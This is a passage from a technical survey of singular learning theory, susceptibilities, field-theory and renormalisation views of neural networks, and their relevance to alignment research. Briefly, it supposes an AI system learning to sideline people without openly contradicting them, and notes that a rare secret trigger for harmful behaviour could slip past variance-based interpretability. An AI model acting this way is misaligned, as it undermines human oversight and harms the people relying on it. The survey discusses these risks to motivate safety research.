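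They used the same 3-million-parameter design and first sorted its sixteen attention heads by behaviour. Some heads attended mainly to the previous token, some to the current token, and two were induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads because removing them mostly hurt the model's predictions of common short sequences. The refined coefficients of all the heads followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the behavioural types. In the second layer, heads with low coefficients tended to follow short rules, such as matching brackets, and heads with higher coefficients had memorised more sequences.

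The measurements also led to new findings. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient than the other on code. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head in turn, and the model predictions that worsened most without this head did involve more punctuation and special characters.

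Another set of curves suggested that, partway through training, the multigram heads in the first layer stopped handling simple sequences and began to support heads in the second layer. The results of interventions were consistent with this. Late in training, blocking the signal from these first-layer heads to a bracket-matching head raised the loss on nested brackets, but by the end it had little effect on the loss on unnested brackets.

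These results rely on the whole curve of estimates over training, because the final values alone would not have separated the heads so clearly. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that any single estimate in a transformer is accurate. They have reason to trust only the order of the estimates, which means that if one head has a higher estimate than another, its true coefficient is probably higher too.

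### Susceptibilities

A refined coefficient gives one number per attention head for each data set a researcher chooses, while susceptibilities give one for each pair of head and token. In a susceptibility, a small change in the training data corresponds to the magnetic field in physics.

Let $q$ be the source of the training data and $q'$ another source, such as legal text. Mix them in the proportions $q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$. The loss on the mixture is $L + h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the old one. Now choose an observable $f(w)$, meaning any quantity that depends on the parameters, and write $\langle f\rangle_h$ for its posterior average under the mixture. The susceptibility of $f$ is the derivative

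$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle f\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ the inverse temperature.

Changing the data multiplies the posterior weight of each $w$ by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$. The new average is therefore a reweighted version of the old one, and for small $h$

$$\langle f\rangle_h = \frac{\langle f\,e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L}\rangle} \approx \langle f\rangle - n\beta h\,\bigl(\langle f\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle f\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\bigr).$$

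The bracket on the right is the covariance of $f$ and $\Delta L$, which measures how much they rise and fall together. So $\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta L)$.

Suppose that sampling has produced four parameter settings, that $n\beta = 10$, and that 1% of the data now comes from the new source, so $n\beta h = 0.1$.

| Sample | $f$ | $\Delta L$ | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
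| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.226 |

The average of $f$ falls from 2.5 to 2.425. The covariance gives the same answer without reweighting. The average of $f\,\Delta L$ is 3.25 and the product of the two averages is 2.5, so the covariance is 0.75 and $\chi = -0.75$. Multiplying $\chi$ by 0.1 gives a predicted change of $-0.075$. If $\Delta L$ had been 0, 2, 2 and 0, the covariance would have been zero and the average would have stayed at 2.5.

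This identity makes the method practical because a researcher can sample around the trained network with SGLD, using only the original data, and then calculate the response to any number of changes to the data. The smallest possible change adds weight to a single token in a single context. The response to that change is a per-token susceptibility, and averaging these susceptibilities over a new data source gives the response to that source.

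### What the responses separate in the small model

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method for neural networks and tried it on the same kind of two-layer transformer. For each attention head, the observable was the rise in loss when only that head's parameters vary. The posterior average of this rise, multiplied by $n\beta$, estimates the head's refined learning coefficient, so the susceptibility roughly measures how fast that coefficient changes with the data.

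Once the head's average has been subtracted, a negative sign means that changes to the head that make a token less likely also tend to make the network worse overall, as one would expect if the head helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the sign is positive, they say that the head suppresses the token, perhaps by favouring a different continuation.

They sampled 20,000 tokens from each data set and arranged the results in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of heads that account for most of the variation.

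The first component was nearly uniform across heads and mainly separated the starts of words from their endings. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads, and tokens that complete repeated patterns from tokens that end words. The same division of heads appeared in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. A third component was somewhat related to closing brackets and to heads known to match brackets, though Baker and colleagues consider it less clear than the second.

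The analysis recovered the induction circuit without information about which heads belonged to it. But the circuit appeared in the second component, which explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer. Researchers recognised it because earlier work had identified its members. In a network with unknown circuits, they would have to decide which of many small components to investigate. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal components to be enough in larger models, and they say that the effect of SGLD's settings on the estimates is poorly understood.

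### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied the next larger model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters and belongs to a family of open research models. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, taken from thirteen parts of the Pile, which gave each token a list of numbers, one per attention head. They then linked tokens with similar lists into a graph and searched it for groups with many links inside and few leading out.

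The search found 510 clusters, many of which separate tokens by function. Asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics fall into different clusters, as do the bracket in "f(x)" and the bracket in "(a)" at the start of a multiple-choice option. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model labeled the clusters, and people reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

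Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters through patterns in the data. Imagine a table with a row for every context, a column for every possible next token, and the true probability of that token in each cell. A standard method of linear algebra, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into patterns called modes. The susceptibility of token $y$ in context $x$ is then

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi .$$

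Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ label modes, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the network's response to a pair of them, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ depend only on the data. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and therefore similar susceptibilities. The formula is a theorem, but the claim that each cluster reflects one dominant mode is still a hypothesis, because nobody knows the full table for natural language.

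As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature. The features came from the larger Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14M model, which may have affected the rate. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading much into the figure, because several features usually describe each token, whereas a token belongs to at most one cluster. The agreement shows that two different methods pick up some of the same patterns, but not that either has found the network's real parts.

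Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, and the clusters from the small model stayed together. When they searched the larger models for new clusters, they found fewer, between 241 and 358, possibly because sampling is harder in more dimensions. Nearly all the published examples concern grammar, formatting, mathematics or code, which are far from the goals and intentions that matter most in alignment.

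### Whether the local posterior encodes structure

Inferring a network's internal structure from susceptibilities depends on the hypothesis that how the network computes its answers is reflected in how the loss changes around its parameters. Wang, Donoway and Murfet motivate this by noting that two networks can reach the same loss by different means, and that a posterior average depends on the loss near a solution as well as at it.

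No one can check this fully on a neural network, because no one knows the complete structure of a trained one. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) studied programs whose structure is known exactly. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. Snikkers and colleagues allowed the machine to misread its rules with some probability, which makes each program a point in a continuous space with a loss landscape around it.

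They then proved two theorems, under stated conditions. The first concerns machines that pass through separate sets of intermediate states for the inputs they accept and the inputs they reject. In the susceptibility matrix of such a machine, certain blocks have rank at most 2, which means that every row of a block is a linear combination of the same two rows. The second is that if a machine has a symmetry, meaning a relabelling of its symbols and states that leaves its rules unchanged, the same relabelling leaves its susceptibilities unchanged.

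Snikkers and colleagues examined 38,019 simple machines that all gave correct answers on the same test strings. The low-rank blocks identified exactly the machines with separate states. Alignment researchers worry about systems that have identical test results but different internals, so this is good evidence for the hypothesis in principle. However, the machines had only five states, and the theorems do not cover neural networks.

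It is also unclear whether these responses correspond to anything that happens in training. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over a posterior around fixed parameters, whereas the effect of new data on a real network depends on how training continues. Repeating that continuation would show how much the response varies by chance, but the susceptibility method does not include this check. The agreement across four networks in the work of Baker and colleagues does not provide it either, because it concerns whether separate training runs produce the same pattern.

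### The argument for alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues support this research by arguing that alignment methods work by shaping the training data, that the data shape a network's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the network generalises. They add that training can settle on a solution that is simpler than the intended one but fits the data less well. They conclude that developers who want to align a system through its data need to understand each link from data to behaviour.

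The claim that alignment methods act through data is mostly descriptive. It fits fine-tuning, learning from human preferences, and constitutional AI, in which a model's judgements based on written principles supply much of the training signal. Reinforcement learning is more complicated, because a model's own actions generate part of the data it learns from. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say that a foundation for alignment must cover this case. Watanabe's theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed source, so it does not cover reinforcement learning.

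There is considerable evidence that data shape structure, at least in small networks. Theorists can show that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. The stages of the small transformer, its code-specialised head and the clusters in Pythia-14M are also consistent with this influence of data on structure. Most of this evidence is correlational, because researchers compared a network's parts with patterns in its data after the fact. A stronger test is to change the data and check whether the predicted structure appears, which Wang and Murfet attempted by using susceptibilities in reverse.

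A network's parameters fix its output on every input, so in one sense structure determines generalisation by definition. The useful claim is that a description simple enough for people to work with can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that mathematicians have yet to clarify this connection.

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer of about 50,000 parameters to solve small regression problems from examples in its input. Between 40,000 and 320,000 training steps, its estimated learning coefficient fell sharply and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Over the same period, the network kept improving on typical problems but got worse on problems with unusually large inputs, so a test on typical problems alone would have missed the decline. Hoogland and colleagues did not show a causal link between the changes inside the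 network and the changes in its performance.

The free energy formula implies that a Bayesian learner can favour a simpler solution over a more accurate one. This is a worry when the intended behaviour departs from a cruder rule only in rare cases. Suppose it does so on one example in a million, improves the log-probability by 1 on that example, and has a learning coefficient higher by 1. The loss gap is then one millionth, and by the formula's two leading terms, the posterior favours the cruder rule until about 16.6 million examples, by which time the exception has come up about 17 times. If the coefficients differ by 100, the exception must come up about 2,150 times before the posterior favours the intended behaviour.

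Whether this happens in practice depends on SGD behaving like the posterior, and the main evidence that it does comes from small regression transformers. The application to human values is conjecture, since no one has measured whether good behaviour is the more complex solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that compressing a finished model, by pruning or other means, could make the problem worse. They also suspect that real-world data contain strong patterns that nobody wants a system to act on. For example, a system might learn that human decisions are comparatively poor and start to sideline people without ever openly contradicting them. In support, they cite research in which a little further training undid safety fine-tuning. That result suggests that current methods change networks only shallowly, but it does not test the free-energy explanation.

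Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam power to answer those who expect trial and error to be enough. Engineers improved early engines by tinkering, but higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents, and safe operation came to require thermodynamics. The analogy supports having some theory of deep learning before systems operate far outside familiar conditions, but it gives little evidence about whether singular learning theory is the right one.

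Resolution expects that singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. For that, it looks to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge unaided.

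## Wide networks as field theories, and renormalisation

Watanabe's theorem applies to a network of fixed size as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Physicists often fix the data instead and let the number of units in each layer go to infinity. In that limit an untrained network becomes one of the simplest objects in field theory, and theorists can add the effects of finite width as corrections.

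### An infinitely wide network is a free field

Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units and a single output:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,h_i(x).$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the response of hidden unit $i$ to input $x$, and $v_i$ is the weight from that unit to the output. Before training, all the weights are random. If they are independent and the $v_i$ have mean zero and variance 1, then $f(x)$ is a sum of $N$ independent terms with the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, this sum becomes Gaussian as $N$ grows. The outputs on any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, and a random function with this property is a Gaussian process.

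A single function, the kernel, then determines everything about the random network:

$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')] = \mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')].$$

The kernel measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. Deeper networks have a kernel too, which theorists calculate layer by layer.

In physics, a field is a quantity with a value at every point, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to $e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the action. For a Gaussian process, the action is quadratic in $f$. Physicists call such a field free because it splits into independent patterns, called modes. The kernel alone then determines the average of any product of four or more outputs.

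### Training with a fixed kernel

A second kernel describes how a network changes under gradient descent. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the steps are very small, the output on an input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x,x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x'),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer for training input $x_i$. The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. It gives the effect that correcting an error on one input has on the output for another.

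In an infinitely wide network with the scaling above, $\Theta$ keeps its initial value throughout training, whereas in an ordinary network it changes as the weights change. It stays constant because the output depends on so many weights that each one hardly has to move. With 10,000 hidden units, shifting every output weight by about 1% in the right direction can change the output substantially. Because $\Theta$ is constant, the equation for $f$ is linear, and the error along each eigenvector of $\Theta$ decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, less than 1% of the first error and 95% of the second remain after five units of time.

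The Bayesian version is just as simple. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, study networks trained with added noise and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The parameters of such a network settle into a Boltzmann distribution. At infinite width, the network's output and the target function split into the eigenfunctions of $k$, with components $f_j$ and $y_j$ and eigenvalues $\mu_j$. Averaged over data sets of $n$ examples, minus the log-probability of the output is approximately

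$$\sum_j\left[\frac{f_j^2}{2\mu_j} + \frac{n}{2\kappa}\,(f_j-y_j)^2\right],$$

where $\kappa$ is the noise temperature. The first term comes from the random network and the second from the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the average prediction:

$$f_j = \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa/n}\;y_j .$$

The network therefore learns the modes whose eigenvalues are well above $\kappa/n$ and largely ignores the others. If $\mu_j = j^{-1.2}$, $\kappa = 3.98$ and $n = 1000$, the network learns 94% of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 6% of mode 1000. With 500 examples, the halfway point falls to about mode 56.

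These formulas cover generalisation as well as training, which few theories of neural networks do, but they leave out feature learning. The hidden units of an infinitely wide network respond to an input almost exactly as they did before training, which is why this limit is known as "lazy" learning. The architecture and the distribution of inputs fix the kernel's eigenfunctions independently of the labels, and training changes only how much each eigenfunction contributes to the network's output. An induction head could not form in this limit, and a researcher looking for circuits would find nothing that was absent from the random network.

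Singular learning theory also adds little here, because a network with a fixed tangent kernel is linear in its parameters. Under squared error, every minimum therefore has the same learning coefficient, so the free energy gives no reason to favour one over another.

Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. Mean-field theory scales the weights differently, so that hidden units keep adapting however many there are, and researchers have applied it to a network that learns modular addition.

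### Finite width adds interactions

A network of finite width departs from the Gaussian process in a way that is easy to calculate before training. Suppose the output weights are Gaussian, and fix the hidden units for a moment. The output on an input $x$ is then exactly Gaussian, with variance

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i h_i(x)^2 .$$

$Q$ is constant at infinite width, but at finite width it varies from one random network to the next, with a variance proportional to $1/N$. Mixing Gaussians of different variances gives a distribution with heavier tails than any single Gaussian. The usual measure of heavy tails is excess kurtosis, $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2 - 3$, which is zero for a Gaussian. For ReLU units whose total input has a standard normal distribution, excess kurtosis is $15/N$, or 0.15 for a layer of 100 units and 0.0015 for one of 10,000.

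A quadratic action cannot produce heavy tails, so the action needs a fourth-order term in $f$, with a coefficient proportional to $1/N$. Physicists call such a term an interaction because it makes the modes influence one another. James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner developed this correspondence in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2021), calculating the corrections with Feynman diagrams and matching them to experiments on simple networks. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin extended the calculation to deep networks. The random variation builds up from layer to layer, so the size of the correction depends on the ratio of depth to width. At first order in this ratio, the tangent kernel begins to change during training, which restores some feature learning.

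This method is reliable when the correction is small. If a network has learned an elaborate circuit, its kernel may be far from its initial value, and the first few terms of the expansion may not describe the network. Physicists have faced similar problems with strongly interacting systems, and renormalisation is one of their main tools for studying such systems.

### Renormalisation on a chain of spins

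The simplest complete example of renormalisation is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of spins $s_i$ that each point up ($+1$) or down ($-1$). The probability of a configuration is proportional to $e^{K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1}}$, where the coupling $K$ measures how strongly neighbours tend to align. $K$ is large when the temperature is low.

Remove every second spin by summing over its two values. The spin $s_2$, between $s_1$ and $s_3$, contributes

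$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{K s_2(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\bigl(K(s_1+s_3)\bigr),$$

which is $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling $K'$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$ gives the same ratio of weights if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$. This is equivalent to

$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K .$$

The remaining spins again form an Ising chain, with twice the spacing and a new coupling. Starting from $K = 1$, repeated steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, approaching zero. The rule follows from the correlations between spins, which are $\tanh K$ for neighbours and $\tanh^2 K$ for spins two places apart. Removing the spins in between doesn't change the correlations among the rest, so each step squares the correlation between neighbours. Spins far enough apart in the original chain are therefore almost independent.

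A fixed point is a coupling that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has two, $K = 0$ (complete disorder) and $K = \infty$ (perfect order). Near the disordered point, $K' \approx K^2$, so a small coupling shrinks quickly towards zero. Near the ordered point, we can track $u = e^{-2K}$, which is roughly the frequency of breaks between neighbouring spins. Each step doubles $u$, since a chain with twice the spacing has twice as many breaks per link.

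Physicists call a quantity relevant at a fixed point if small values of it grow under coarse-graining, irrelevant if they shrink, and marginal if they stay the same. When a coarse-graining step enlarges the spacing by a factor $b$, a small departure from the fixed point typically changes by a factor $b^y$, where $y$ is positive for a relevant quantity. For $u$, $b = 2$ and $y = 1$.

The two-dimensional Ising model has another fixed point, at the critical temperature of its phase transition. Near such a point, materials with different microscopic details follow the same large-scale laws because the details in which they differ are irrelevant, a property called universality. A similar property in networks would be useful to alignment researchers, because a conclusion about one network would then apply to others that differ only in irrelevant ways.

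*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) applies the idea to images. In its simplified model, parameters $y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots$ describe the statistics of a class of images. The first controls overall brightness variation, and later ones control finer detail. Merging each block of $b \times b$ pixels into one multiplies $y_i$ by $b^{2-2i}$. With $b = 2$, each step multiplies $y_0$ by 4, leaves $y_1$ unchanged and divides $y_2$ by 4. After five steps, $y_2$ has shrunk by a factor of 1,024. A classifier that only has to tell coarse images apart can ignore all but the first few parameters.

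### The claim that deep learning is renormalisation

Deep networks also process an image in stages, and their later layers tend to respond to larger and more abstract patterns. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, argued that the resemblance to renormalisation is exact for one kind of network, the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has a layer of visible units $v$ that hold the data and a layer of hidden units $h$. It assigns each joint configuration a probability proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$, where the energy $E$ depends on the weights. A deep network can be built by stacking these machines, with each one trained on the hidden units of the one before.

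Mehta and Schwab compared this with a renormalisation method from Leo Kadanoff. Let $H(v)$ be the energy function of the original spins. Kadanoff's method introduces a smaller number of coarse spins $h$ and links them to the old ones through an adjustable function $T(v,h)$. The coarse spins then have the energy function $H'(h)$, given by

$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_v e^{\,T(v,h)-H(v)} .$$

If $T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h)$, the right-hand side becomes $\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$. This is the weight that the Boltzmann machine gives to its hidden units, so the hidden layer and the coarse spins have the same distribution.

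The algebra is correct, but its crucial step is a definition that works for any weights, even random ones, so it does not establish that training finds a good coarse description. To support that claim, Mehta and Schwab relied on an experiment and on a further condition, that $\sum_h e^{T(v,h)} = 1$ for every $v$, which holds when the machine reproduces the distribution of the data exactly.

Mehta and Schwab trained a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on samples from a 40-by-40 Ising model slightly above its critical temperature. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew larger in higher layers, as they do in Kadanoff's picture. The architecture did not encode which spins were neighbours, but training included a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Any efficient compression would be expected to produce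 compact blocks when nearby spins are strongly correlated and each unit can keep only a few connections. Mehta and Schwab judged the match with renormalisation by the shape of the blocks and the look of the reconstructed samples, which is weaker evidence than comparing the couplings between hidden units with the values that renormalisation predicts.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's first objection was mathematical. Kadanoff's method adjusts $T$ until the original and coarse systems have the same free energy, but they showed that equal free energies don't guarantee that the model matches the data. For example, a fair coin can be described by giving heads and tails a weight of 1 each, for a total of 2. A model that gives them weights of 0.5 and 1.5 has the same total, and therefore the same free energy, but it predicts heads only a quarter of the time.

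Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping depends on the stronger condition, which the counterexample violates. For the coin, the sum over $h$ is 0.5 for heads and 1.5 for tails, but the condition requires it to be 1 for both. They acknowledged that a typographical error in their paper, an "if and only if" where the implication runs only one way, may have caused the misunderstanding.

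The reply deals with the counterexample but not with a larger objection. In the final version of their paper, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick pointed out that the stronger condition also holds for two unrelated systems, so that, in their example, a cat could count as a renormalised dog. If $T$ does not depend on $v$, the sum can equal 1 while the hidden units carry no information about the data.

More generally, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued that renormalisation requires someone to specify in advance what the coarse description must preserve. Physicists usually want to preserve large-scale quantities such as magnetisation. A Boltzmann machine learns from raw data without any such instruction, and nothing in the data marks one pattern as signal and another as noise. They concluded that renormalisation resembles supervised learning, in which people specify the answers they want. They left open whether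 ideas such as fixed points would give concrete insight into learning algorithms.

### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues' proposal for "scale-aware interpretability" partly answers this objection. The researcher chooses which quantity to preserve, such as a network's accuracy on a task or its tendency towards a dangerous behaviour, and states how much error is acceptable. Greenspan and colleagues use renormalisation theory as a source of questions and design requirements for interpretability tools, and do not claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense of physics.

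They call coarse-graining implicit when a network carries it out itself, and explicit when a researcher applies it to a finished network. Their clearest implicit example is the diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It is trained on images with varying amounts of random noise and learns to remove the noise a little at a time. Heavy noise hides everything except the overall composition, so the model determines the composition first and the textures later when it generates an image. The noise level acts as the scale. The match with physics is incomplete because a diffusion model learns an approximately reversible process on individual samples, whereas renormalisation changes the description of a system in equilibrium.

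Language models also track patterns at different scales. The topic and the speaker persist over long passages, while grammatical roles change from word to word. But nobody trains these models to coarse-grain, so their internal scales are harder to identify.

The main example of explicit coarse-graining is feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with a small dictionary may find a single feature for scientists, which splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary is larger. Dictionary size therefore acts like a microscope's resolution. It is unclear whether the finer features are part of the network or are produced by the autoencoder. Greenspan and colleagues want a tool's resolution to match the finest structure the network has learned.

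The property they want most is separation of scales, meaning that fine details can vary without much effect on coarse behaviour. Write the internal state of a network as a pair $(c, r)$, where $c$ contains the features that the researcher keeps and $r$ everything else. Let $X(c,r)$ be the quantity of interest and $\hat X(c)$ the prediction from the coarse features alone. The desired statement is

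$$|X(c,r) - \hat X(c)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every permitted } r .$$

Suppose that $X$ scores how dangerous an action is, that the limit is 0.5, and that $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If a researcher can show that $\hat X(c)$ stays below 0.4 for every value of $c$ in some class of situations, then no action in that class can exceed the limit, because the bound covers whatever happens in the discarded details. This would be a worst-case guarantee, but it requires a coarse description small enough to check completely.

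The difficult part is proving a useful $\varepsilon$. A simple way to bound the effect of a disturbance is to multiply together the maximum factors by which each layer could amplify it. If each factor is 1.5, the bound after 30 layers is about 190,000 times the original disturbance, which is useless. In a renormalisable system, the factors for irrelevant quantities, such as $y_2$ in the image example, are below 1 at each step, so discarded details become less important at larger scales. Nobody has shown that trained networks have this property for a behaviour that matters to safety.

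Greenspan and colleagues also allow for a weaker, probabilistic version, which they consider more achievable. In this version, the discarded part has only a small influence given the likely joint behaviour of fine and coarse features. The difference between the two versions matters most for rare events. Suppose a direction in a network's internal activity is zero on almost every input but takes the value 10 on one input in a million. Its variance is only 0.0001, so a method that ranks directions by variance would discard it, even though it would be the most important direction if that input were a secret trigger for harmful behaviour. Physics has a related case, the "dangerously irrelevant" quantity, which shrinks under coarse-graining but still changes the large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list it among the ways their approach could fail.

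Greenspan and colleagues propose a two-stage plan modelled on the history of sparse autoencoders, which grew out of a simple theoretical model of how networks store features. They would first build a small model using synthetic data with a built-in hierarchy of features, so that researchers could watch a network learn a hierarchy they already know. They would then develop a general tool that extracts descriptions at several scales from real networks. They warn that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones, and that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest models.

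### Looking for scale, locality and fixed points

The Ising chain has everything renormalisation needs: distance as the scale, interactions only between neighbouring spins, and one rule that applies at every step. A neural network has none of these by default. Candidates for the scale include the eigenvalues of a kernel, the noise level, the length of a passage of text and the depth of a layer, and they need not agree. The direction is also open to dispute. A classifier discards detail as an image passes through its layers, which looks like coarse-graining, but training adds finer distinctions, which looks like the reverse.

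Peraza Coppola and colleagues have worked out what happens if the eigenvalues of the kernel provide the scale. They start from the infinitely wide network and add a quartic interaction, which can represent finite width or a change in the loss. They then remove the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, which the network cannot learn from the data it has. Let $A$ be the sum of the squared errors $(f_j - y_j)^2$ over the modes that remain and $B$ the same sum over the modes they remove. The interaction is approximately

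$$nU(A+B)^2 = nU(A^2 + 2AB + B^2),$$

where $U$ is its strength. Averaging over the removed modes turns the middle term into a multiple of $A$. The original action already contains such a term, $nA/2\kappa$, so to a first approximation the removed modes only alter the noise temperature:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa'} = \frac{1}{\kappa} + 4U\langle B\rangle .$$

This corresponds to replacing $K$ with $K'$ in the Ising chain. Predictions using the renormalised temperature matched simulations more closely than predictions that ignored the interaction or treated it as a small correction.

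The calculation also shows where the analogy fails. The interaction links every pair of modes, however far apart in the ordering, so it is not local. The rule for updating the parameters changes with the number of modes already removed, so the flow has no ordinary interacting fixed point. The interaction also has no single exponent $y$, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues can only place its exponent within an interval of length 1. In the simplest case they consider, with $\mu_j$ proportional to $j^{-1.2}$, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4. The whole interval is positive, so the interaction is still relevant.

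Networks of this class show a form of universality, a familiar feature of renormalisation. The more examples a network is trained on, the fewer modes are left to remove and the less the interaction can grow, so networks that differ on small data sets all come to resemble the same Gaussian process on large ones. This is the limit without feature learning. The theory covers only weak interactions, so it does not imply that a large language model becomes more Gaussian with more data.

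Peraza Coppola and colleagues also used their equations to calculate how to change $\kappa$ and $U$ so that a system with 500 training examples would make the same errors as one with 1,000, on the modes the two share. Halving the data without adjusting the parameters gave larger errors, and the adjustment removed the difference. They tested this by simulating the field theory itself, with power laws they had chosen, so the result confirms the calculation but provides no evidence about networks trained on real data.

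*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing such evidence. It studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. The network had 500 hidden units and learned to add numbers modulo 97 from half of all possible pairs. In 30 training runs, accuracy on the other half reached 99% between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

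Hidden units have no positions, so Chen and colleagues had to define a distance between them. They measured the coupling between two units by how the loss responds when both change in size together, then arranged the units in a line so that strongly coupled ones were close to each other. They merged neighbouring units in pairs, reducing 500 units to 250, and compared the average coupling between first neighbours, and between second neighbours, before and after. They repeated this at 13 points in training and five strengths of weight decay. Fitting a linear map to the 65 results gave two scaling exponents, from which standard formulas yield five critical exponents, which describe how quantities change near a phase transition. These agreed with direct measurements to within 1–10%.

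The agreement is notable, but several choices weaken it as a test. All five critical exponents depend on the same two numbers, so the comparison provides far fewer than five independent checks. Chen and colleagues fitted the renormalisation map to training runs around the transition they wanted to explain, instead of deriving it from the network's equations. One of the map's two eigenvalues is about $-1.62$, although the formula $b^y$ with a real exponent can only give positive values. The interactions are also only weakly local. In the Ising chain a spin interacts only with its immediate neighbours, but here the average coupling between the most distant units is almost half that between the nearest. Chen and colleagues call their account an effective description, since variation between training runs takes the place of thermal fluctuations.

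Both studies show that researchers can define a renormalisation procedure for a network and obtain consistent numbers from it. No one appears to have published an experiment in which renormalisation predicted a previously unknown fact about a trained network and measurements then confirmed it. A convincing test for alignment would be to state in advance how much a network's behaviour can change when someone disturbs the features the theory classes as irrelevant, and then to search for the disturbance that changes it most.

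## Computational mechanics: predicting representations from the data

Renormalisation requires someone to decide what a coarse description must preserve. Computational mechanics specifies this for a network that predicts sequences, which must preserve whatever information the past contains about the future. Researchers who know the process that generates the training data can calculate this information before they train a network, then look for it in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input.

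### Belief states

A hidden Markov process has a state that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a symbol and then either keeps its state or changes it, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose there are two states, A and B. State A emits 1 with probability 0.8, state B emits 1 with probability 0.2, and both otherwise emit 0. After each symbol, the process keeps its state with probability 0.9.

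An observer who knows these rules still has to work out which state the process is in. The belief state is the observer's probability for each hidden state, given the symbols so far. If the observer starts from even odds and sees a 1, Bayes' rule gives state A a probability of

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8}{0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2}=0.8 .$$

The process may then switch, so the probability of A at the next step is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. A second 1 would raise it to 0.84, and a 0 would lower it to 0.43.

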